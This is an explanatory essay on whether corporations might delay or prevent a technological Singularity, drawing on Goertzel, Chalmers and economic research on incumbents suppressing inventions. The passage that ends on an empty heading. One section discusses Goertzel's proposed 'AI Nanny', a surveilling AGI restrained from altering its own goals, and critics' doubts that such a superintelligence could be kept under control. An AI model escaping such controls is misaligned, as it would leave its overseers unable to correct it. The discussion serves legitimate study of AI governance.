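# Could corporations slow or block a technological Singularity?

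## The claim that corporations would oppose a Singularity

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that human affairs as we know them cannot continue. The usual proposed route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. In March 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that large corporations might oppose a Singularity because it could make money and shareholding meaningless. Many of the people who first commented on the idea disagreed, arguing that companies have to compete and that any company that held back would lose out to one that did not.

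### The intelligence explosion and what could stop it

The reasoning behind the Singularity goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

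In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the idea its popular name and said he expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He thought nobody could prevent it. Even if every government feared the outcome, he argued, each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only let somebody else get there first. Nineteen years later, Goertzel's critics made the same argument about companies instead of governments.

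In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) recast Good's reasoning as a set of premises that critics can challenge one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after AI+. He keeps the timetable loose on purpose, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

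The last step rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in its capacity to design intelligent systems. Each generation would then gain at least as much, in percentage terms, as the one before. If the thesis is false, the gains can shrink. For example, if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle, but he finds the thesis plausible because small differences in human talent seem to produce large differences in what people design.

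Corporate resistance would fall under what Chalmers calls "defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, and all three of his premises are qualified with "absent defeaters". His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could destroy the technology that AI research depends on, the people able to build the machine might not want to, or somebody might stop them, perhaps by legal, financial or military means. Chalmers calls disinclination and active prevention "motivational" defeaters and thinks they are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeater.

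A corporation could contribute to either disinclination or active prevention. If it shelves its own research out of disinclination, a Singularity could still happen as long as other capable builders are willing to continue. Active prevention, such as buying up rivals, suing them or lobbying for a law against their products, can also affect builders who don't share the company's reluctance. Chalmers doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point about it, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent a Singularity, because holding back would raise the chance of a foreign power building the machine first.

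### Goertzel's premises

Goertzel made his case on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, in *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?* (2012). The post is short and conversational. With his later comments under it, the argument comes to six premises:

1. A large corporation has goals, and a way of reaching decisions, distinct from those of the people who work in it.
2. Those goals are fixed. A public company exists to maximise shareholder value, its worth to its owners, which investors usually measure by its share price and dividends.
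3. A Singularity threatens shareholder value. It brings extreme uncertainty, it may abolish money and scarcity, and it may abolish shareholders as well, by turning them into something no longer human.
4. Corporations will foresee this.
5. They can act together against it.
6. A tamer alternative exists that would keep money, shares and corporations in place.

Goertzel concludes that corporations will try to act against a Singularity, but he does not claim that they will succeed. He says they might fail because they consist of people, whose values shift and who may leave for other structures as a Singularity approaches. He expects corporations to fight these departures, but he expects most individuals to go along with the change because their goals are vague enough to adapt.

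The support for these premises is uneven. Goertzel argues at some length that corporate goals are fixed and that a Singularity threatens them, but he introduces corporate foresight only as an "if". The threat also combines two very different dangers to shareholders, uncertainty and the end of money. A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the share, while the possible gain has no ceiling, so a wide spread of outcomes need not put investors off. Plenty of people buy shares in risky companies for that reason. The argument depends on the end of money, which would wipe out the gains along with the losses.

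Goertzel moved towards that view after readers objected. In a comment, he agreed that corporations will keep embracing new technology as long as it seems likely to make them more money. But he suggested that large corporations would band together to slow progress when they came to believe that further progress would make money obsolete and that some available alternative would preserve a money economy.

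This narrower claim is easier to defend but much harder to test. A company that spends billions on AI research is no evidence against it, because its directors may not yet expect money to lose its value. Even directors who expect money to become meaningless in ten years won't necessarily resist. If they stop work and a rival carries on, money becomes meaningless anyway and their shareholders have given up ten years of profit. If every company stops, each could still gain by quietly starting again. A company benefits from holding back only when something compels all the companies to do so at once. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise about joint action, which Goertzel hardly discusses, and his tamer alternative must also serve as the means of enforcement.

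### The AI Nanny

That alternative is the AI Nanny, Goertzel's name for a mildly superhuman AI meant to postpone or prevent a Singularity. He had proposed it six months before the post, to protect humanity at large. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes it as an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, that would be about as far above people as people are above apes. It would watch the world through surveillance networks and control a huge force of robots. Strong inhibitions would keep it from changing its own goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent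 AI.

Goertzel argued for building the Nanny because he believed that nobody can practicably halt technological progress, that destruction keeps getting cheaper, and that human monitoring keeps falling further behind. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably launch a good Singularity. He proposed making the Nanny temporary because he judged a permanent or very long constraint on new technology undesirable. He called the scheme odious but necessary, and thought the same of government.

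In the 2012 post, Goertzel expects large corporations to push for a version of the Nanny in which they survive as part of its worldwide bureaucracy, and he jokes that they may prefer merging with it to the "utter uncertainty" of a Singularity. This version could hardly be the same as the 2011 design, whose mandate to abolish the practical scarcity of food, water, housing and computers comes close to what corporations are supposed to dread. Owners who wanted to keep a money economy would have to remove that mandate, and they would have little reason to keep the 200-year limit. Goertzel's journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) presents the Nanny as one way in which Chalmers's motivational defeaters could come about. It allows for both a Nanny that prevents a Singularity forever and one that delays it until people understand it better.

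Several critics doubt that anyone could build a Nanny in time or keep it safe. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, says that a Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time a Nanny is finished, somebody else will probably have built an ordinary system one level more intelligent, making the Nanny obsolete. He allows that an enormous worldwide project might stay ahead of everyone else, but says a single breakaway group could still ruin it. According to LessWrong, a forum on AI and rationality, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that building a safe Nanny requires solving most of the problems involved in building a superintelligence friendly to humans. *First human upload as AI Nanny* similarly objects that Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent and hard to control.

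On the safety point, Goertzel answered that keeping an AI's goals stable seemed to him far harder if it rewrites itself than if it is not allowed to. That is reasonable, but it does not solve Chalmers's timing problem, which is worse for a group of corporations. To stop everyone else, they would first have to lead the field, which would mean hurriedly building something very close to what they feared. They would also need to overpower the world's governments or win them over, since Goertzel accepted that a Nanny would require either a unilateral seizure of power or unusual cooperation among powerful states.

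The 2011 essay raises another difficulty for the 2012 post, because in it Goertzel had already accepted the competition argument. Discussing writers who wanted to give up dangerous technologies, he remarked that the world's power is spread over many states and multinational corporations, and that if some of them curtailed technology, many others would not follow. He thought China and Russia would see an opportunity if the United States stopped.

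### The replies under the post

The first commenter on The Multiverse According to Ben applied the competition argument to Intel, writing that the chip maker could not refuse to build its next generation of processors because it needs ever more advanced technology to stay in business. Any corporation that tried to stop a Singularity, the commenter argued, would fall far behind its nimbler rivals. Another reader observed that three of the ten largest companies in the world, Apple, IBM and Microsoft, were already working on limited forms of AI. A third argued more generally that the smartest company will always serve its shareholders best, so companies will race towards greater intelligence whether they welcome it or not.

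Intel is a good example for a reason the commenter did not give. A chip maker decides only whether to build its next processor, which customers will buy for many other purposes as well as AI research. To resist a Singularity, it would have to turn down ordinary, profitable business year after year because of a distant danger. But the example assumes that rivals exist, that they can build the same thing, and that companies cannot agree to hold back or get a government to restrain them all. A firm that dominates its field, or that the law protects from new competitors, has much less reason to fear being left behind.

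A reader who signed as Peter A disputed that corporations would have a motive to oppose a Singularity. He described a corporation as a group of people under the command of its dominant shareholders, who want wealth and power. He argued that scarcity has already ended for these shareholders without changing their goals. He expected them to embrace any technology that makes them richer and try to monopolise it, and so to seek control of a Singularity rather than oppose it. Another commenter predicted a "closed-source" Singularity for much the same reason. This view and Goertzel's lead to different expectations about corporate conduct. Owners who want control will buy promising start-ups, keep their methods secret and continue the research, while owners who want to prevent a technology will buy the start-ups and close them. The two can look alike from outside for the first year or two.

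Another objection was that money would survive. One reader suggested that, with fusion power and cheap desalination, people would want bigger things, such as a private spaceship to Alpha Centauri, until resources ran short again and some system had to ration them. If so, the threat to shareholder value shrinks to ordinary business risk, and corporations lose the motive the argument gives them for opposing a Singularity. Goertzel argues instead that economic exchange is a product of material scarcity and will matter less as technology reduces that scarcity. Much economic thought supports this link between exchange and scarcity. Marszalski, in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, observes that economics has always revolved around scarcity, whatever the ideology behind it. Nobody can settle in advance whether scarcity would end, but this may not matter much for predicting what companies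 will do, since directors act on what they expect and few of them plan for the end of money.

The remaining objection came from a commenter called Raven, who thought that competition drives technology forward and that governments are the main threat to progress. A regulator could easily kill off self-driving cars or private spaceflight, and could try to stop a whole line of research, such as work on stem cells, on environmental or ethical grounds. Another commenter in the same thread regarded business and government as a single "duopoly" that allows only what supports both. Both comments concern the government's power to restrict technology. A company acting alone can't bind its competitors, but a law can, so a corporation that seriously wanted to hold back a technology would do well to work through the state. When a government restricts a technology in such a case, a corporation's interests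 may still be the reason.

### Whether a corporation has a will of its own

Peter A and another commenter, Vance Woodward, also rejected Goertzel's premise that corporations are "self-organizing, coherent minds". Woodward replied that they are legal constructs that exist by fiat, a way for society to allocate liabilities. If he is right, "what corporations want" just means what their owners and managers want, and those people might welcome a Singularity even if it ended their company.

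Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which Goertzel discusses in the post, presents the opposite view. In it, corporations become superintelligent, rewrite themselves, leave Earth for computers in space and deal with one another through elaborate auctions. Goertzel found this "not wholly implausible" but expected money to fade in importance once intelligence passed the human level. The novel still exposes a gap in his reasoning, because a corporation with goals of its own could just as well favour a Singularity if it stood to become the superintelligence.

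Stross had given up on the Singularity by 2017, when he dismissed it as warmed-over religion in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress, but he still called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He argued that they pursue goals, replace their human parts much as a body replaces cells, and can dispense even with a chief executive who damages the business. Whatever a company sells, he said, its implicit goal is revenue, because without revenue it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over. Cory Doctorow drew the same comparison on Boing Boing (2017), adding that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally command. Some years earlier, Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* had described the market as a machine for maximising profit, a goal that for a long time was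 close to human welfare but never identical to it.

These essays are thin evidence because they argue by analogy, and *Quiet Babylon* admits that its thoughts were put together in haste. Comparing corporations to organisms also supports both sides. Stross notes that companies sometimes stop competing on products and instead use lobbying and legal fights over new technologies to keep money coming in. His example is the car industry, which spent money on politicians to get laws that favoured cars over buses and trams. Corporations could plausibly resist a Singularity this way. But an organism that dies without revenue cannot pass up a profitable product for long. By Stross's figures, the life span of a typical company in the S&P 500 index also fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, which gives such a company little reason to worry about the distant future of money.

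*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, makes a more careful case for corporate agency. It defines an agent as anything that represents how the world is, has aims, and acts on its representations to serve those aims. A group can meet this definition without any mysterious group mind, and its position on a question can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose three directors vote on whether a new technology threatens their company and whether the company could stop it, and all agree that the company should try to stop it only if both answers are yes.

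| | Is it a threat? | Could we stop it? | Should we try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. To have a coherent policy, the board must override a majority on at least one question. If it follows the votes on the two reasons, the company will fight a technology that two of its three directors would leave alone. If it follows the vote on the policy, it must deny something that most of its directors believe. List and Pettit proved that no method of combining judgements that treats all members and all questions alike can guarantee a consistent result.

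This result is enough to answer Woodward. A company's policy can differ from the wishes of the people who run it, so it is sensible to ask what the company will do. But Goertzel's argument also requires companies' goals to stay fixed on shareholder value whoever sits on the board, and the result doesn't show what a company's goals are or how firmly it holds them. Competitors, investors who can dismiss directors and, in some places, company law all push companies toward that goal, with varying strength. These pressures also make it unnecessary to treat companies as organisms, since a firm whose managers lose their jobs whenever the share price falls will behave much as Goertzel describes, whether or not it has a mind.

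### Which firms, and what would count as resistance

Goertzel treats large corporations as a single bloc, and this may be the weakest part of his argument. One reader cited the internet as evidence that old companies with a vested interest will try to break a threatening technology, while new ones will try to co-opt it and sell their own version.

Three kinds of company have different interests in AI progress. Some are incumbents, firms already earning profits from products that AI would displace. They have a motive to resist long before anyone doubts the future of money, because they gain less than a newcomer would from an invention that reduces their existing profits. Economists call this the replacement effect. Companies that only use AI can slow it down unintentionally by adopting it late, which leaves its makers less money for research. The companies that build AI, above all the frontier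 developers that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the only ones that could hold it back just by stopping work, but they also have the most to lose by stopping. A company can belong to more than one group, as when its own laboratory invents a replacement for its best product.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) expects corporations to press ahead with AI and humans to revolt, the reverse of Goertzel's picture of stubborn corporations and pliant humans. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people expecting the technological one, whether or not it arrives. AI companies, their workers and the businesses that depend on them could form a wealthy and powerful bloc in defence of AI, while opposition would come from groups who know the technology mainly as lost jobs and lost autonomy.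 This too is conjecture, supported by analogies with the Luddites and other movements. Like Goertzel's narrowed claim, it assumes that expectations may change behaviour well before any machine forces a change.

Goertzel is also unclear about whether corporations would prevent a Singularity or only delay it. His title asks whether they will prevent one, but he writes in his comment about slowing progress towards one. A delay requires only that the capable builders hold off for a while, voluntarily or not, whereas prevention requires every capable builder in every country to hold off permanently. Chalmers's timetable runs to centuries, so his conclusion would still hold if a company delayed AI by twenty years, though those years might matter enormously to everyone alive at the time.

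Since no Singularity has happened, the evidence has to come from cases in which companies had reason to resist some lesser technology, or to slow the development of AI itself. Four questions make such cases comparable:

- What motive did the firm have to resist?
- What means did it have?
- How long did any delay last?
- What ended it?

Motive matters most when a company did hold something back, because companies shelve products for many reasons, such as technical failure or fear of a lawsuit. The leaders of several AI companies called for slower development in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. Whether this resembles what Goertzel predicted depends on whether they also had shareholders in mind. A company's means determine whether it could restrain only itself or others as well.

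The best evidence for Goertzel's view would be a case in which a firm suppressed a technology it could have sold, to protect its existing business, and kept rivals from supplying it for decades. The case would support him even more if the delay ended only when a court or government intervened, since competition would then have failed to end the suppression as his critics expect. Delays of a few years that ended with a rival's product on the market, and with the reluctant firm rushing to catch up, would support the critics. Companies that keep building AI even though their own leaders expect it to upend the economy would also support the critics. These companies come closest to Goertzel's condition that a firm can see the end of money coming, so they provide the fairest test of his claim available before a Singularity.

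## When a dominant firm shelves an invention, and when competition prevents it

Since the 1960s, economists have asked why a profitable firm might leave a good invention unused. Their work supports Goertzel if an incumbent can keep rivals out, and his critics if it cannot.

### Why an incumbent gains less from an invention

Richard Gilbert's 2006 review *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it can earn if it invests in research, minus the profit it would earn if it did not. A newcomer with nothing to sell earns nothing if it doesn't invest, so its incentive is the whole profit from the invention. An incumbent has to subtract the profits it already makes.

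In 1962, Kenneth Arrow compared a monopolist's incentive to invent with that of an inventor selling to a competitive industry, for an invention that makes an existing product cheaper to produce. Suppose each unit costs *c* to make before the invention and a smaller amount *c′* afterwards. A monopolist facing no threat of entry earns *P* with the old method and *P′* with the new one, so the invention is worth *P′ − P* to it. In a competitive industry, firms sell at cost and make no profit, and an outside inventor can license the new method to all of them for a royalty on each unit. If the invention cuts costs so far that even a monopolist would now charge less than *c*, the inventor can set the royalty that brings the price to the monopoly level and collect all of *P′*. The inventor's incentive is then larger than the monopolist's by *P*, the monopolist's old profit.

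When the saving is smaller, the inventor can charge a royalty of at most *c − c′* per unit, because firms would go back to the old method rather than pay more. The inventor therefore collects *c − c′* on every unit that the competitive industry sells. The monopolist saves the same amount per unit but again gains less, because it sells fewer units to keep the price up. This is called the "replacement effect" because the monopolist is partly replacing itself.

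In Arrow's algebra, the gap between the two incentives grows with the size of the invention but never exceeds *P*, and the ratio between them steadily falls. A company that earns $10 billion a year from its old products has at most $10 billion a year to lose, which is small compared with an invention worth trillions. So the replacement effect is a good reason to expect companies to be reluctant about modest improvements, but not about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

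The effect is also less reliable for new products than for cheaper processes. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate when the new product is a substitute for the old one but not identical to it. In its model, this happens when the new product is better and separate firms would otherwise sell the two. A single owner can price both products so that they don't undercut each other.

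### Why an incumbent may buy an invention anyway

Arrow's monopolist had no rivals who could invent. Once a rival can, an incumbent that does nothing no longer keeps its old profits, and the comparison changes. Gilbert and David Newbery followed this through in a 1982 article on patents. Suppose that an incumbent and an entrant bid for the sole right to an invention. If the incumbent wins, it stays a monopolist and earns *M*. If the entrant wins, the two compete, and the incumbent earns *I* while the entrant earns *E*. The entrant will bid up to *E*. The incumbent will bid up to *M − I*, the amount it stands to lose. The incumbent therefore wins when

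*M − I > E*, which is the same as *M > I + E*.

In words, the incumbent outbids the entrant if one monopolist earns more than two competitors earn together. This is usually true, because competitors drive down each other's prices. The exception is an invention so good that it makes the old product worthless. Then *I* is zero, *E* equals *M*, and the two firms bid the same.

The incumbent can meet the condition without using what it has bought, since *M* can come from the old product. Norbäck et al. (2020) credit Gilbert and Newbery with showing that an incumbent may develop a patent and leave it unused to protect its market. Economists call such patents "sleeping patents". A patent lets its owner stop others from making the invention for about twenty years, and American law does not require the owner to make it. An unused patent is weak evidence of suppression on its own, though, because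 many patented ideas are not worth producing.

Other economists soon questioned how often pre-emption would happen. Gilbert and Newbery had concluded that even a monopolist that was bad at research would outspend better researchers to patent an invention first. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this holds only if nobody can resell a patent. If firms can resell patents, an entrant that is more efficient at research always patents first. But the entrant can then sell its patent to the incumbent, which can shelve it, so Salant's correction affects who does the research more than what happens to the invention.

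Uncertainty is a more serious complication. Gilbert and Newbery proved their result for research in which spending determines the date of discovery, and argued only informally that it also holds when the outcome is uncertain. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* examines that conjecture. When the date depends on luck, an incumbent that speeds up its research may end its own existing profits sooner. An entrant has no such profits to protect, so in this case the replacement effect works against pre-emption.

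### A worked example

Suppose a firm's old product earns it 100, and a monopoly in a new product would earn 120. Research on the new product costs 10, and deploying it costs another 30. If a rival launches the new product and the firm does nothing, the old product earns only 10. If both firms launch it, each earns 60 before costs.

| | Stand still | Research and shelve | Research and deploy | Best choice |
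|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival in prospect | 100 | 90 | 80 | Stand still |
| A patent would keep the rival out | 10 | 90 | 80 | Patent and shelve |
| Nothing keeps the rival out | 10 | 0 | 20 | Deploy |

Customers would pay more for the new product, but they get it only in the last case. In the middle case, the rival's presence makes things worse in one way, because the firm now spends 10 on research just to make sure nobody uses the result.

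An incumbent that plans to shelve an invention will also outbid a rival that wants the patent in order to use it. If the incumbent earns 100 when it wins the patent and 10 when the rival does, the patent is worth 90 to the incumbent. If the two firms' products can bring in at most 120 together, and the incumbent would keep 10 of that, the rival could earn at most 110. Deployment would cost the rival 30, so it would bid no more than 80.

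These results depend on the numbers. A firm with an effective patent will deploy the new product if the product would earn it more than 130, whether or not a rival is waiting. In the last case, if a price war pushed each firm's earnings from the new product below 50, the incumbent would do better by not deploying the product and earning its 10. That would not delay the technology, because the rival would already be selling it.

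In Goertzel's unusual version of the example, the invention would make money meaningless, so it would be worth nothing to shareholders however impressive it was, and a protected monopolist would certainly shelve it. Without protection, shelving it would only cost the firm the profits it could still make before money became meaningless.

### Whether anyone can shut rivals out of AI

AI looks much more like the last row of the table than the middle one. A drug company can patent a molecule, and a rival who wants to sell it has to wait or pay. An AI patent usually covers one technique among several that might do the same job, and the patent publishes that technique. A laboratory can keep its methods secret, but releasing a product still shows competitors that the thing can be done. Researchers also change employers and take their knowledge with them. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey complains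 in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that American non-compete clauses hamper this movement, but they do not stop it.

Computer chips are easier to withhold than ideas. By Frey's figures, Nvidia supplied about 92% of the specialised processors used to train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A company in that position could slow everybody down by refusing to sell, but it has little motive to do so because it would be turning away eager customers for its main product.

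A long enough lead might also shut rivals out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts two families of models. In one, a firm's past research has no effect on its chance of making the discovery today, so no firm can pull ahead and all compete hard until one succeeds. In the other, which includes Gilbert and Newbery's, spending determines the outcome, and even a tiny lead makes the rival give up because it knows it will lose. The leader can then behave as if it had no competition.

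Recursive self-improvement would make AI more like the second family, because each advance would help produce the next. A leader whose rivals had given up could slow down, which is the opposite of what Goertzel's critics expected from competition. But rivals would give up only if they knew they were beaten. If they thought a lucky discovery could still put them ahead, they would keep going, and so would the leader. Writers on AI have their own race models, which are relevant to the companies' calls for a slowdown in 2026.

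That leaves buying competitors and getting the law changed. There is good evidence on both from outside AI.

### Drug projects bought and dropped

In the early 2000s the American company Questcor had a monopoly in a type of hormone drug, which it sold as Acthar for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, later entered development for the American market. Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen in 2013 but did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, filed a complaint accusing Questcor of thwarting a challenge to its monopoly.

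Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, studied how often incumbents buy unfinished drug projects to shut them down. They first worked out when such a deal would be profitable. An owner will finish a drug only if the expected profit justifies the remaining development cost. An incumbent with a similar drug gains less from finishing the new one, so it gives up at a lower cost than an independent owner would. The incumbent therefore closes projects that cost too much for it to finish but that an independent owner would continue. Neither would close a project that cost nothing to finish. Buying a project to close it is worthwhile if the profits the incumbent expects to protect at least equal the project's expected value to its owner, minus what the incumbent can recover by selling off the remains.

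To test this, the three economists followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010, tracking each project before and after any change of owner. They counted a project as overlapping if the company that acquired it already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same condition in the same biological way. About 22% of the projects were acquired, and nearly a quarter of those overlapped.

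After a purchase, drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's own were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than projects that didn't. The two groups had shown no detectable difference before the purchase. Most of the gap came from projects that stopped at once and never restarted, and Cunningham and colleagues found no sign that buyers deliberately dragged out the work. The drop was concentrated where few competing drugs existed and where the buyer's own patent still had a long time to run. This fits the theory, because those buyers had the most profit to protect.

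The economists had to infer the buyers' motives. Companies reported ending only 14% of the projects, so the economists treated a lack of activity as a sign that a project had stopped. They also checked several innocent explanations. The result held for companies with a single drug, so buyers were not just picking the best project from a bundle. Only 22% of the inventors went on to work for the buyer, which makes it unlikely that the buyers mainly wanted the staff. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the price at which a company must notify the FTC, while other purchases did not. That pattern is hard to explain unless some buyers wanted to avoid attention.

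By their conservative estimate, 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. This is strong evidence that firms will pay to suppress a competing technology in an industry where one purchase can remove a specific competitor, but not that they can suppress a whole field. The data typically included 13 products that targeted the same condition through the same mechanism, and without killer acquisitions the industry's rate of development would have been only a little more than 4% higher. The effect on the public is also uncertain, because the hope of selling to an incumbent may encourage people to start companies.

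The theory is also relevant to Goertzel's premise that corporations can act together, because it suggests that a group of companies could remove a single threat without any agreement between them. When several incumbents would benefit from the end of a start-up, each would like one of the others to pay for it. This free-riding gets worse as the number of incumbents rises, but in the model the chance that at least one of them buys the start-up still goes up, because there are more possible buyers. Removing a steady stream of threats would be much more expensive, particularly if founders learned to start companies in order to be bought. Frey notes that large technology companies have been buying stakes in promising AI start-ups, but buying a stake does not shut a company down, and most investors want the companies they invest in to grow.

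### Reluctant incumbents in hard disks

Hard disk makers faced a choice closer to the last row of the table. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) studied the industry from 1981 to 1998, when companies entered and left and new technologies replaced old ones. Established manufacturers had reason to move early to new products because they wanted to pre-empt their rivals and because innovation cost them substantially less than it cost entrants. But a new product would take sales from their old ones. To separate these three forces, Igami built a model of competition between manufacturers and fitted it to their records.

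Despite both advantages, incumbents were reluctant to innovate because they feared losing existing sales. This fear accounts for at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants, which an earlier version of Igami's paper describes as a gap in timing. The incumbents were late to the new technology, but customers could still buy it from entrants.

Goertzel was right that a corporation may hold back a technology that threatens its profits, even when it is well placed to lead. The commenter who defended Intel under the 2012 post went too far in assuming that a company facing competition will always press ahead. Some hold back and lose ground to their competitors. To argue that the technology will still arrive, the critics need only the weaker claim that somebody else will build it.

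### Rulers who feared the railways

A government can bar everyone within its borders from using a technology. In 1850 the United States had 14,518 km of railway, Britain 9,797 km and Germany 5,856 km. The Habsburg Empire had 1,357 km, and Russia, by far the largest of these countries, had 501 km. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) use these figures in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* to ask why rulers would block a technology that makes their country richer when they could tax the gains.

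Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think the group most likely to block a technology is one that has political power and expects to lose that power because of the technology. They think the usual explanation, that groups block technologies that would lose them money, is mostly wrong. Those groups cannot block anything without political power, and the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines, failed to. People who have power and expect to keep it have no need to block a technology, since they can take a share of the proceeds.

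Their model makes the point with a monopolist that also runs the country. Blocking a rival's better technology costs *C*. The monopolist keeps power with probability *q* if it blocks and a lower probability *s* if it does not. Power brings in taxes of *T* from the citizens. As before, *P* is the profit on the old product, and *R* is the revenue from taxing the rival's new one. The monopolist blocks when

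*(q − s)T + P − sR > C*.

If the firm's power is safe whether or not it blocks the technology, *q* and *s* are both 1 and the first term disappears. The firm will then block only if *P* exceeds *R* by more than *C*, and a good enough technology makes *R* larger than *P*. Most of the danger of blocking therefore comes from the difference between *q* and *s*.

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson then ask how a ruler's security affects the choice to adopt or block a new technology. In this second model, citizens replace the ruler if a challenger, who would always adopt the technology, would leave them better off even after the losses from the upheaval. Adopting the technology raises output, which benefits citizens, but it also reduces the ruler's advantage over challengers. The table applies their formula to a technology that raises output by 10%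 and halves that advantage. The ruler multiplies the chance of staying in power with the technology by 1.1, because there is more to tax, and compares the result with the chance of staying in power without it.

| Ruler's advantage over challengers | Chance of keeping power after adopting | Chance after blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | Adopts |
| Moderate | 75% | 90% | Blocks |
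| Very large | 100% | 100% | Adopts |

In the model, a ruler may block a new technology when he has a position worth protecting and could lose it. A ruler with no advantage adopts the technology because citizens would replace him if he didn't, and a ruler who cannot lose power adopts it because he has nothing to fear. The model also implies that rulers are more likely to block a technology with a small benefit than one with a large benefit.

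Acemoglu and Robinson interpret nineteenth-century Europe in this way. British and German landowners felt secure and let industry grow, although it threatened the value of their land. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary felt insecure and resisted it. The historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that the Austrian state saw railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Russia's resistance lasted about thirty years, from the failed Decembrist uprising of 1825 to defeat in the Crimean War, which showed the tsars how vulnerable their backwardness had made them. Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation of the difference between the countries speculative, and the poorer empires would probably have built fewer railways anyway. Still, Russia's rulers delayed a major technology for decades, and military defeat did more than domestic competition to end the delay.

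### Where large companies stand now

Acemoglu and Robinson insist that their theory differs from the theory that monopolists protect their profits, so applying it to companies takes some care. A company loses its position when rivals take its customers, and it cannot ban a technology for everyone, as a tsar could. The middle position is still easy to recognise in business.

The frontier developers are closest to the ruler with no advantage. Frey put the share of Microsoft and OpenAI in the commercial market for language models at about 70% in September 2025, but customers can switch to Anthropic or Google, so even a developer with a large share has to keep improving its models. Nvidia is closer to the secure ruler, and it sells more chips as AI advances. The companies to watch for attempts to slow AI are those with a valuable old business, good political connections and a product that AI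 might replace. They include some publishers and professional services firms, and a large technology company may fit the description in one of its markets while leading in another.

Such companies lack a tsar's powers, but they have other ways to resist an innovation. *Technology for me, not for thee* (2023), a column in The Jordan Times by the historian Harold James, describes two strategies for large firms under threat: they can say that the innovation is dangerous, or they can ask for protection on grounds of national or economic security. As an example of obstruction, James cites the American railway companies, which lobbied against the highways that car makers wanted. He saw some of the 2023 warnings about AI the same way, noting that Elon Musk had signed a call for a moratorium and then turned out to have invested in a competitor to OpenAI. Musk's investment is a reason for suspicion,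 but a warning can serve a company's interests and still be correct.

Governments have their own reasons not to hold back AI for the sake of established companies. A state that does so risks falling behind its rivals, as Russia had by the end of the Crimean War. Cadets at West Point made a similar point to Chalmers. Companies can get protection more easily when it seems to do the country little harm, as with a licence that only large firms can afford. Whether they have obtained such rules would have to be checked against the record of lobbying on AI.

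Frey is more worried about rules of this kind than about deliberate suppression. In Frey's account, breakthroughs come from many people trying different things, while large organisations are better at refining what already works. Incumbents then lobby for longer patents and licensing requirements that keep the experimenters out. One of Frey's examples is Japan, where about two-thirds of research went into better processes, which served the country well in car making but badly once the frontier moved to software. Differences between countries have too many possible causes to prove much about companies. But if Frey is right, corporations could delay a Singularity without even thinking about one.

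This failing would differ from the one Goertzel described, and more competition would remedy it. Competition may need help from the state. Frey gives American antitrust policy much of the credit for the growth of the computer and internet industries, because it made IBM sell its products separately and broke up AT&T, the telephone monopoly.

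## AT&T, magnetic recording and packet switching

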